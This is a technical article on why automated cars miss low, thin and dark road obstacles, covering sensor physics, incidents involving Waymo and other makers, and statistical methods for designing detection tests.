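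Engineers cannot simply lower the threshold, because the estimate of the road surface also has errors. In a dip with a radius of 2,000 metres, the road 50 metres ahead lies 62 centimetres above a flat plane extended from the car. An error of 0.1 degrees in the lidar's tilt shifts everything at 100 metres by 17 centimetres. Fitting the surface in small patches reduces these errors but leaves few points in each patch. From a roof 2 metres high, neighbouring rows of lidar points land about 9 metres apart on the road at 100 metres. A patch 10 metres long then holds one or two rows, and the obstacle's own points can raise the estimated surface to their height.

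Software can also compare each point with its neighbours in the same row instead of measuring its height above a plane. A box 10 centimetres high at 100 metres blocks beams that would otherwise have reached the road up to 5 metres farther on, so those few points are nearer than the points to their left and right. A crest or dip in the road shifts the whole row instead. A test team can try this on old recordings if it saved the points from before ground removal.

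### Dark, shiny and thin objects, and bad air

A lidar beam is narrow enough to land entirely on most objects, so only the returning light spreads out. The power that comes back varies as

*P* ∝ *ρ* · cos *θ* / *R*²

where *ρ* is the share of light that the surface reflects and *θ* is the angle by which it faces away from the beam. If a lidar can detect a white box that reflects 80 per cent of the light at 200 metres, it detects black rubber that reflects 5 per cent only up to 50 metres.

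Polished metal reflects a lidar beam away like a mirror, so the lidar may receive nothing or place a false object behind the surface. Clear glass lets most of the light through, so the lidar measures whatever is behind it.

Lidar can miss a chain across a driveway because the chain is thin. At 30 metres the scan rows are about 5 centimetres apart, so a level stretch of chain 1 centimetre thick has roughly a one in five chance of lying on the centre line of a row. Even then, much of the beam passes above and below it. A sagging chain crosses several rows but returns only a few isolated points, which a filter meant to remove raindrops can delete.

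That filter exists because water in the air also reflects light. Spray behind a lorry on a wet motorway can appear as a solid object. Fog also weakens the beam in both directions. If visibility is *V*, about exp(−6*R*/*V*) of the light remains after the round trip to an object at distance *R*. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, that is 5 per cent for an object 50 metres away. A camera keeps about 22 per cent of the object's contrast, because the light it receives makes the trip only once. Radar loses very little, because fog droplets are far smaller than its wavelength.

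A highly reflective object, such as a road sign, can return so much light to a lidar that false points spread around it and hide what stands beside it. Waymo redesigned its newest lidar to reduce this effect and to penetrate heavy spray, though its announcement gives no measurements. Narasimhan and colleagues report no such spreading and little loss in fog with Aeva's sensors, but they support this with example images, not a controlled comparison.

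### What cameras lose

Cameras have the finest resolution. One of the narrow-angle cameras on the Aeva test car covers about 3 centimetres per pixel at 100 metres, so the box is five pixels high in the camera image but takes up only one row of the lidar scan. In the image, the box is a patch that differs from the asphalt and could also be a road repair or a shadow. The software has to judge which it is from the patch's appearance or from how it changes as the car moves.

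A camera needs contrast to pick out an object such as a tyre on the road. If the road has a brightness of 10 units and the tyre differs from it by 2, the contrast is 20 per cent. Low sun scattering inside the lens can add 90 units across the whole image, which cuts the contrast to 2 per cent. Darkness shrinks the difference itself until it is lost in the camera's electronic noise. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software since 2024 over crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

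Dirt, water and snow on the lens have a similar effect. A single drop blurs a broad area of the image because the lens is small and the drop is so close to it. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a 2025 study for NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues tested how lasting damage and build-up affect cameras, radar and lidar. They made samples at three levels of severity, including sandblasted acrylic for the optical sensors and panels coated with asphalt or epoxy for radar. They mounted the sensors on a car and compared clean and degraded readings of a target vehicle. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned.

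In tests on complete cars, some driver-assistance features shut down, some performed worse and some showed no change. A shutdown alerts the driver, but a feature that keeps working over a shorter range gives the operator no sign of the change. The moving tests used a vehicle as the target, so they probably understate the effect on detecting a tyre, which returns far fewer points even before any are lost.

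Even with clean lenses and good light, software can miss an object it has not learned to recognise. The AevaScenes detection task, for example, has 16 classes, including cars, pedestrians, animals and traffic signs, but none for lost cargo. Software trained only on such labels has not been taught to report a mattress in the lane. Adding sensors does not automatically solve this. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026), an article in a German engineering newspaper, describes unreliable recognition of unusual scenes as a problem that Tesla's camera-only cars share with Waymo's.

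### Braking tests with reflective clothing

Clothing can make even a pedestrian an unusual object to a car's sensors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking on a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road in front of it (IIHS, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

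The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. The strips were similar to those on road workers' clothing. Researchers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20. The cars used low beams except in one set of runs, which used high beams with the dummy in black and no street lighting.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
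|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The percentages show each car's average speed reduction before it reached the dummy. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux and the car slowed by 82 per cent. In the study behind these figures, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent and the Subaru in 2 per cent.

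Darkness explains only part of the result. High beams raised the Honda's speed reduction for the black-clad dummy from 0 to 40 per cent and the Mazda's from 30 to 68 per cent, which is consistent with a camera that lacked light. But neither car slowed at all for the dummy with the strips, even though the strips made it more conspicuous, and the Honda did worse with the white clothing under 20 lux than under 10. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient, or the algorithms too brittle to handle variations in a pedestrian's appearance at night. IIHS considers the cause unclear.

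The Subaru uses two forward cameras, which measure distance by comparing their views, while the Honda and the Mazda combine one camera with radar. Three models are too few to rank the designs, but the result shows that a second type of sensor may help little if the software acts only on what the camera recognises.

These are driver-assistance systems, so the findings do not carry over directly to a robotaxi with lidar, but the method of testing with different clothing does. A team that tests with one dummy in one outfit learns little about how a system responds to other outfits, and IIHS's own standard test had always used a black shirt and blue trousers.

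### Close to the car and beneath it

A car's own body hides the ground next to it. Suppose a roof lidar stands 2 metres above the road and 2.2 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 1 metre high. The beam that just clears the bonnet reaches the road 2.2 metres in front of it. The lidar cannot see an animal 25 centimetres tall that is within about 1.6 metres of the front of the bonnet. Waymo's short-range lidars, lower on the body, cover much of this zone.

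Many other cars use ultrasonic sensors to cover the area close to the car, but these also have gaps. If a sensor half a metre above the road sends sound in a cone that reaches 30 degrees downwards, the cone's lower edge meets the road 87 centimetres away. A kerb 10 centimetres high drops below the cone at about 70 centimetres, so a warning can stop before the car reaches the kerb. Slanted surfaces also deflect the sound, and thick clothing absorbs it. The transducer must stop vibrating before it can register an echo. If that takes a thousandth of a second, the sensor cannot measure anything closer than 17 centimetres.

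None of these sensors points under the car. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo Jaguar ran over a cat called KitKat that had crawled beneath it in San Francisco's Mission District. Mission Local (2025) reports that footage from a shop camera shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. Two witnesses said it had been in front of the car for five to eight seconds before that. A woman crouched by the tyre to coax the cat out, then moved back. Within seconds the car drove off, and a rear tyre hit the cat.

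Waymo first said the cat darted under the vehicle as it was pulling away. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reports that after the footage appeared, a spokeswoman said the company's own video matched it. She confirmed that the cars have no sensors in the undercarriage and no view of the road below them. She also said the car had left once the pedestrian was out of its path.

The software could not detect the cat at the moment of departure because the car's sensors had no view underneath it. The repair depends on whether the software had detected the cat earlier, in front of the bumper, which is still unknown. If it had not, the car needs better detection at close range. If it had, the software lost or discarded an object that went under the car and never came out. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, favours the second explanation and told Mission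 Local that automated cars "don't have a memory." That is too sweeping, because tracking software commonly keeps track of a hidden object for a while, though it may well not do so for 25 seconds.

Engineers could fit sensors under the car, as the shop's owner and the woman both proposed. Software could also keep the car stopped until an object that disappeared under it reappears, which needs no new hardware but can strand the car after a false detection. The woman's crouching was another clue, but Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies vehicle technology, told The New York Times that the car probably could not infer a problem from her posture. A human driver might have asked her what was wrong.

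### Holes and standing water

A hole is harder to detect than an obstacle of the same size because the hole's near edge hides most of it. A sensor at height *H* can see the far wall of a hole of width *w* at distance *R* only down to a depth of about *w* · *H* / *R*. At 30 metres, a roof lidar 2 metres up can see only the top 4 centimetres of the far wall of a trench 60 centimetres wide, even if the trench is a metre deep.

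The angle this strip fills is *w* · *H* / *R*², so it shrinks with the square of the distance, while the angle of an upright obstacle shrinks only in proportion to distance. With rows 0.1 degrees apart, at least one row hits the 15-centimetre-high box from 86 metres away, but a row reliably hits the trench only from 26 metres. For a sensor at bumper height, that distance falls to 13 metres, which is less than the stopping distance at 50 km/h. Internal documents at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had recorded trouble with holes.

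Lidar and cameras can detect standing water, but neither shows whether it is 2 centimetres deep or 60. A roof lidar's beam meets water 100 metres ahead at an angle of about one degree, and at that angle still water reflects nearly nine tenths of the light forward, away from the sensor. The pool may appear as a gap in the lidar data and as a patch of reflected sky in the camera image.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The sensors had detected the hazard, and the fault lay in the decision to keep going. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

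On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Three weeks later, when NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall, the final remedy was still in development. These restrictions work only as well as the forecast. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded San Francisco intersection and another became disabled elsewhere, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes the traffic jams to the cars' inability to navigate flooded streets. The recall covered higher-speed roads, so the two events may not share a defect.

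A detailed map could supply the missing water depth. Still water is level, so subtracting the mapped height of the road's lowest point from the height of the water's edge gives the greatest depth. The calculation fails if the water is flowing fast or has washed the road away.

### What combining sensors can and cannot fix

Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, works best when they fail for different reasons. Fog weakens lidar but barely affects radar. Cameras work poorly in the dark, but lidar still works because it emits its own light. In Fortune (2025), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo showed recordings in which lidar detected people about to enter the road whom the cameras had missed.

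Adding sensors helps less when they share a cause of failure. The earlier example, in which letting either of two sensors trigger braking cut misses from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, assumed unrelated errors. If 4 of those 10 percentage points instead come from situations that both sensors miss, such as an obstacle under the car or a trench ahead, the pair misses 4.4 per cent. A third sensor with the same weakness lowers that only to just over 4 per cent.

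Fusion can also discard the reading from the only sensor that was right. This can happen when a system acts only if its sensors agree, as the emergency braking did with radar and camera on the Tesla that hit the fire truck in Culver City. It can also happen when the software fails to match detections of the same object. If the lidar puts a tyre at 50 metres and the camera estimates 60, the software may treat the detections as two unconfirmed objects and drop both.

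A fault in the weighting is harder to notice. Take the earlier figures again: 1,000 harmless things for every real obstacle, 10 per cent misses and 1 per cent false alarms for each sensor, and braking above a probability of 1 per cent. The lidar reports a tyre and the camera reports nothing. The odds that the tyre is real are

1/1,000 × 0.90/0.01 × 0.10/0.99 ≈ 1/110

or a probability of 0.9 per cent, so the car does not brake. But the camera's miss rate of 10 per cent is an average over all conditions. If it misses 60 per cent of black objects on unlit roads, the last factor becomes 0.60/0.99, the probability rises to 5 per cent, and the car should brake. The software needs each sensor's miss rate for the conditions at hand, and a test programme has to measure it.

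Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, draws the opposite conclusion from such conflicts. In an August 2025 post, he wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety. He also claimed in support that Waymo's cars cannot drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing there since 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* attributes Musk's criticism of lidar to its price. Teslarati reports that, in the exchange that prompted the post, the head of Uber put the price of a modern solid-state lidar at 500 dollars.

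Waymo considers the conflicts worth accepting. Waymo (2026) concludes from more than 200 million miles that safe driverless operation at scale needs cameras, lidar and radar together. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai says that visibility in training was far better with all three than with any removed, and that AI cannot make up for what the sensors never picked up. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, concedes part of Tesla's case, accepting that extra sensors add complexity and that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or building an assistance product. But he argues that with weak sensing, safety stops improving too early for a car meant to be far safer than a human driver.

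Both companies are defending designs they have already built, and their crash records cannot show which design is safer, because the fleets also differ in maps, streets and supervision. Musk's question is fair when applied to crude fusion rules, and radar did cause false braking in Teslas. But removing a sensor only hides the uncertainty about the tyre. A car with lidar and cameras can log a disagreement between them for engineers to examine, while a camera-only car that overlooks the tyre has no second reading to compare. That makes the camera-only design harder to defend in a driverless car than in one whose owner is watching the road.

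| Sensor | Typical miss | Cause | What else can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Tyre, plank or kerb in the lane | Weak echo, coarse elevation resolution, stationary-object filtering | Lidar; camera in good light |
| Lidar | Obstacle 15 cm high beyond about 85 m | Gaps between rows | Camera in good light |
| Lidar | Any object lower than the ground threshold | Ground removal | Camera; the same lidar's unfiltered points |
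| Lidar | Black, mirror-like or glass surfaces; chains | Too little light returns | Camera in good light; radar for metal |
| Lidar | Objects in dense fog or spray | Droplets scatter the beam | Radar, for large objects |
| Camera | Dark objects at night; anything against low sun | Too little contrast | Lidar; radar for large or metal objects |
| Camera | Unfamiliar objects or clothing | Gaps in training data | Lidar, if software reacts to shapes it cannot name |
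| Camera | Objects behind dirt, water or snow on the lens | Blocked or blurred image | A neighbouring camera; lidar; radar |
| Ultrasonic | Kerb close to the bumper; soft or slanted surfaces | Cone passes over it; weak echo | Short-range lidar; low-mounted camera |
| All | Animal or person under the car | No sensor points there | None; only a record of what went under |
| All | Hole more than about 25 m ahead | The near edge hides it | None reliably; maps and reports from other cars |
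| All | Depth of standing water | The surface hides the road | None; a height map of the road |

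## How to test a car against low and thin obstacles

A car travelling at 48 km/h can avoid a tyre that its lidar first detects 50 metres ahead, but a car at 105 km/h will hit it. A test therefore has to start from the distance at which the car must detect an object to avoid it.

### Required detection range

A car needs room to react and room to brake. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, it needs

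*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) needs about 113 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a 1-second delay. It travels 29 metres during the delay and 84 metres while braking. At 30 mph (48 km/h), it needs about 31 metres. The delay has to cover the scans the software needs to confirm a detection, the computing, and the build-up of brake pressure. On a slippery road, or with a lorry close behind, the car may have to brake more gently.

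| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 31 m | 43 m |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 61 m | 88 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 113 m | 170 m |
| 75 mph (121 km/h) | 146 m | 221 m |

Solving the same formula for speed turns a test result into a speed limit:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

If a car reliably detects a timber beam only within 50 metres, it should not exceed about 64 km/h on roads where there may be timber.

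Some researchers call for much longer detection distances. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 to 200 metres or more as the stopping distance of a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h. Narasimhan and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells long-range lidar, want a car at 60 mph to detect obstacles at 400 metres, where the formula gives 99 metres. Detection at 400 metres allows about 15 seconds, enough to plan a lane change or slow down gently. The stopping distance is a better pass mark, because a car that detects the tyre any later will hit it unless it can swerve.

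### Choosing the targets

The targets should differ in height, width, material and colour, because each property affects the sensors differently. They should include chains and gate arms, because Waymo's cars have hit both.

| Target | Typical size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre on its side | 65 cm across, 20 cm high | black rubber, weak radar echo |
| Timber beam | 10 cm high, 2 m long | height close to that of the road surface |
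| Kerb | 10–15 cm high | same colour and material as the road |
| Short post | 10 cm wide, 60 cm high | one column of lidar points |
| Chain across a driveway | 1 cm thick | a few isolated lidar points |
| Gate arm | 10 cm deep, 1 m above the road | open road visible beneath it |
| Wooden pallet | 14 cm high | mostly gaps |
| Control: steel plate | 2.5 cm high | radar may cause false braking |
| Control: manhole cover | level with the road | radar may cause false braking |
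| Control: flattened cardboard box | 1 cm high | camera may mistake it for an obstacle |

The car can drive over the last three, which matter as much as the others because a car that brakes for everything would pass every test that requires it to stop. The pallet is the hardest test of the car's height estimate because a standard European pallet is 144 millimetres high, exactly the Cybercab's ground clearance. The body might just clear it, but the wheels would hit it.

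Pairs of targets that differ in only one property help engineers find out why a car missed an obstacle. A team can paint one tyre white and leave another black, or wrap one of two identical beams in metal foil. It can also use boxes 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 centimetres high to test how detection depends on height. If the car stops for the 20-centimetre box but hits the 15-centimetre one at every speed, engineers should suspect a fixed height threshold, such as the one used for ground removal. If the detection distance falls steadily as the boxes get shorter, the gaps between lidar rows are a more likely cause.

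Thin targets are worth extra test runs. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compares roadside lidars of different resolution and finds that sparse points reduce detection of small and slender road users most. The effect is probably greater for a post or a chain, since both are thinner than a cyclist.

Foam copies would protect the car, but most radio waves pass through foam, so a radar that misses a foam beam might still detect a wooden one. Real objects are better, with a trained test driver who steers into an empty neighbouring lane at a marked line to avoid hitting them. If the car has not begun to brake by that line, the team records a miss. After any contact, the team has to check the sensors and their alignment before the next run.

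### Light, weather, angle and speed

A camera can easily detect a tyre on a dull afternoon and miss the same tyre at night. Useful lighting conditions include full daylight, low sun ahead, a lit street, and an unlit road with low and then high beams. Tests should include both rain and a wet road after rain, because a wet surface reflects differently. The approach can be straight, round a bend or over a crest. The target should lie in the centre of the lane in some runs and in the path of a wheel in others, and a vehicle ahead should sometimes hide it until the last few seconds.

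For radar, the choice of target may matter more than the weather. *EviScope* (2026) counts radar echoes from 774,688 labelled objects in TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. The share of objects that returned no echo differed by up to 82 percentage points between object classes at 100 to 150 metres, but by at most 10 points between weather conditions or times of day within any distance band.

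Ten targets, four speeds, three light levels, three kinds of weather and three approaches make 1,080 combinations. Instead of testing them all, a team can choose runs so that every pair of values occurs at least once. This takes at least 40 runs, because each run covers only one of the 40 pairs of target and speed. These runs will reveal a car that misses black objects at night, but they may not reveal one that misses them only when the road is also wet. The team should therefore add runs for any three values that, given the physics of the sensors, could plausibly cause a miss together.

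### A separate log for each sensor

A car can pass every run while one of its sensors detects nothing. Among the nearest objects in *EviScope*, the detection software found 82 per cent of those that returned no radar echo and 89 to 96 per cent of those that returned at least one. Other sensors made up for most of the missing echoes, so the echoes' absence had little effect on the combined result. At 100 to 150 metres, the software found a slightly larger share of the objects without an echo than of those with 6 to 15 echoes. The comparison does not isolate the value of radar, since objects without an echo also differ in class and size.

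Invented figures for a tyre and a car at 65 mph, which needs 113 metres, show how a pass can mislead:

| Sensor | Detects the tyre steadily from, by day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 150 m | 45 m |
| Lidar | 85 m | 85 m |
| Radar | 25 m | 25 m |
| Result | stops in time | hits the tyre at 61 km/h |

A team that logged only whether the car stopped would record a pass by day and might skip the night test. The separate logs show that only the camera detected the tyre in time, so anything that weakens the camera could cause a collision.

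The log should record the distance from which each sensor detects the target continuously, because a detection that appears at 140 metres and disappears at 130 may not trigger braking. It should also record each sensor's detections before and after filtering, and the number of lidar points on the target. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) gives an example in which a car 14 metres away received about 2,000 lidar points and one 63 metres away received 39. If the number of points is proportional to area, a box 40 centimetres wide and 15 high would receive fewer than one point at 63 metres.

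Their planned software shows a practical way to keep such logs. It runs the camera and lidar detectors once, stores every candidate object however low its score, and then uses the stored candidates to train the program that combines the detectors' results. A test team that does the same can try a new fusion rule on old runs without driving them again. The combining program can only rescore objects that the lidar detector has proposed. If the lidar detector never proposed the tyre, a clear camera detection would not help, and the team could learn why only from the separate log.

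### How many runs are enough

If the true miss rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

Thirty runs without a miss therefore still allow a miss rate of 9.5 per cent, or nearly one tyre in ten. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs. If the car misses once, the team needs more runs to support the same conclusion:

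| Miss rate to rule out | Runs needed with no miss | Runs needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The team has to set the number of runs before testing starts. If it keeps adding runs after each miss until the results look good, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

Independence is harder to achieve than the number. Three hundred runs past the same tyre on the same patch of asphalt in one afternoon mostly repeat one test. Suppose a team does 30 runs on each of ten days, and runs on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones:

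300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

The limit on the miss rate rises from 1 per cent to 3.8 per cent. Varying the tyre, its position, the time of day and the stretch of road between runs is cheaper than adding runs. The resulting rate applies only to the mix of conditions and the software version tested.

Measuring detection distances instead of counting passes can reduce the number of runs. Suppose the car first detects the tyre steadily at 140 metres on average over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, standard tables for 30 runs give a factor of 3.06. The team can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of detections happen beyond 140 − 3.06 × 8, or about 115 metres, which just meets the requirement at 65 mph. The weakness of this method is that it assumes a bell curve. If a filter discards the tyre, the car misses it entirely rather than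 detecting it slightly late, and 30 good distances don't show whether this can happen.

The same calculation applies to the control objects. 300 runs over a steel plate without false braking show only that the false-braking rate is below 1 per cent, and at 1 per cent the car in the earlier example braked needlessly ten times for every real obstacle. Measuring false alarms rarer than that requires long recordings from ordinary roads.

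### The Dongchedi tests in China

Single runs can teach a lot, as the largest public test of this kind in recent years shows. In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi published videos of 36 car models with driver-assistance systems in 15 staged accident scenarios. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports an average pass rate of 35.74 per cent, with one attempt per scenario. No model passed every scenario, and 15 models failed every highway scenario.

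Dongchedi closed a real highway for six of the scenarios, as Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes:

- a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car;
- a construction zone blocks the lane after little warning;
- at night, a construction zone forces a merge beside a truck that juts into the lane;
- at night, an unlit car stands across two lanes;
- a vehicle joins the highway and cuts across the lanes;
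- a boar runs across the road.

In the night construction scene with the truck, 47 per cent of the cars avoided a collision. Only a Tesla Model X avoided the boar. It failed one highway test, a separate scene in which it drove into a well-marked construction zone. A Tesla Model 3 failed only the boar test, where it recognised the animal but did not slow down enough. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) also notes that the Model 3 detected a construction barrier and steered round broken-down vehicles. The Leapmotor C10 hit the back of a truck at night despite its lidar.

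The city test had nine scenarios. Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* reports that 11 of the 26 cars hit the mannequins in one scene. Luo reports that 58 per cent of cars stopped safely when a child ran into the road.

Critics objected that Dongchedi had not controlled enough variables, and some alleged that people had interfered with cars or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had treated every car alike, that the results describe only the scenarios tested, and that it had not meant to rank brands. The allegations remain unproven, but even if they are false, a single attempt per scenario is a weakness. At 95 per cent confidence, a car that passes once could still have a miss rate of up to 95 per cent.

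Differences within one brand suggest that chance may affect the results. Electrek reports that Aito's top model, the M9, failed the truck scene while the cheaper M7 passed it. If all 36 cars had the same 36 per cent chance of passing each scenario, about one of them would pass at least five of the six highway scenarios. A car with that chance would almost never pass 13 of all 15 scenarios, as the Model X did. Even so, the Model X's true failure rate in scenarios of this kind could be as high as about 36 per cent.

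The pass rates for the harder scenes probably overstate how well the whole field would have done. Luo writes that every model ran every scenario, but Electrek reports that Dongchedi kept only the best car of each brand for some difficult ones. Damage also took cars out of the test, such as a Mercedes C-Class that broke its radar when it hit the boar. Electrek got the "216 crashes" in its headline by multiplying 36 cars by six scenarios, and it acknowledges taking some poetic licence.

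The tests give only hints about low obstacles, since the scenarios used barriers, vehicles, people and an animal. Shao Mingfeng, an executive at the carmaker Voyah, which did not take part, told Luo's readers that the whole industry has difficulty recognising non-standard obstacles.

### The US braking rule and its steel plate

The United States has a rule against false alarms from one object that cars can drive over, but no matching test for low obstacles. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online eCFR, defines such a system as one that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". The only obstacles in its tests are a dummy vehicle and adult and child mannequins.

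For the false-alarm test, the tester fixes a steel trench plate, the kind road crews use to cover holes, flat on the track. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. The car drives towards it in daylight at 80 km/h, starting at least 5 seconds away. The car fails if its system adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to the driver's braking. In a second false-alarm test, the car drives between two parked dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

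A carmaker could pass the plate test by making the car ignore everything near the road surface, and no other test in the standard would reveal this. A test programme can catch it by pairing the plate with a timber beam of the same width and requiring the car to drive over the plate but stop for the beam.

The standard's test conditions also leave out much of what causes misses. The track has to be dry and free of debris, the sensors clean and the air clear. The car may not drive towards or away from a low sun, pass under a bridge, or pass anything else within 7.4 metres of its path. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and lit streets. These limits make results repeatable from one laboratory to another, and the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes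 the aim as preventing crashes "in a controlled testing environment". A team that tests low obstacles can add the excluded conditions to its own tests.

The rule is not yet in force. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a briefing by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that a court challenge to it is on hold and that the transportation department announced a change in March 2026. The proposal followed on 24 November and would move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is still a proposal open to public comment.

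NHTSA says it wants the delay because the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it confusing that the department is fast-tracking driverless cars at the same time.

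### Long-range datasets and small debris

Public datasets let a team test detection software on thousands of recorded scenes before using it on the road. Until recently, most had labels only out to 70 or 100 metres, less than the stopping distance at 65 mph. Ghilotti and colleagues, from the trucking company Torc Robotics and Princeton University, recorded highway driving with 37 sensors on a semi-truck. People labelled 165,000 moments from the recordings, marking the positions of objects in three dimensions up to 400 metres away. One category of label covers road obstructions such as lost cargo, cones and potholes.

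They trained existing detection programs on these recordings and scored them with mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

| Program | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | camera | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| BEVFusion | lidar and camera | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

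The camera program almost stopped locating objects beyond 150 metres, while the one with lidar lost about a third of its score. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the grid into which many programs divide the road. Covering a longer distance with the same computing power requires larger cells, in which small debris and lost cargo disappear. One planning program they tested covers 250 by 250 metres with 200 by 200 cells, each 1.25 metres wide. A box 40 centimetres square covers about a tenth of such a cell.

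These scores do not include a separate figure for debris. If the average weights all nine categories equally, a program that scores 30 per cent on eight of them and misses every obstruction scores 27 per cent overall. A buyer of detection software should ask for the score by category and by distance. The obstruction category also mixes lost cargo with cones, which road authorities design to be easy to see, so even that score may overstate how well the software detects debris.

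Camera software has improved since then. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the distant part of an image before searching it, which raised the detection score beyond 250 metres from 18.5 to 32.6 per cent. In one comparison, the enlargement cut the score within 50 metres from 69 to 61 per cent. The scores measure whether a program finds an object in the image, which is easier than locating it in space. To sort objects by distance, the team compared their height in the image with the average height of their class. This works for cars and trucks, but lost cargo has no typical height, so the method cannot estimate an unknown object's distance.

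*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) addresses debris more directly. Researchers placed odd objects on roads and labelled them in lidar data, because earlier datasets relied mainly on camera images. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists buckets, chairs and surfboards among these objects and adds results for simple methods. One method, which combines several neural networks, had an object recall of 17.7 per cent. To flag 95 per cent of the lidar points on unexpected objects, it would also have to flag 37 per cent of the normal points, far too many for a car to brake on. These methods were adapted from ones for camera images, so software designed for lidar should do better.

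### Objects that nobody thought to include

A test can measure the miss rate for a tyre, but repeating it does not show how the car responds to objects that were not tested. Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety researcher at Beihang University in Beijing, made the same point about training in Dongchedi's video, saying that rare situations carry high risk but the systems have not learned them because they are missing from the data.

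A team can estimate how much its list leaves out. Road crews log what they pick up, and a rule from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, uses such a log to predict how often something new will turn up:

share of new kinds ≈ number of kinds found exactly once / number of objects found

If a crew has collected 500 objects and 40 kinds appear only once, about 8 per cent of its next finds will be of a kind it has not found before. The list of targets should grow until that share is small.

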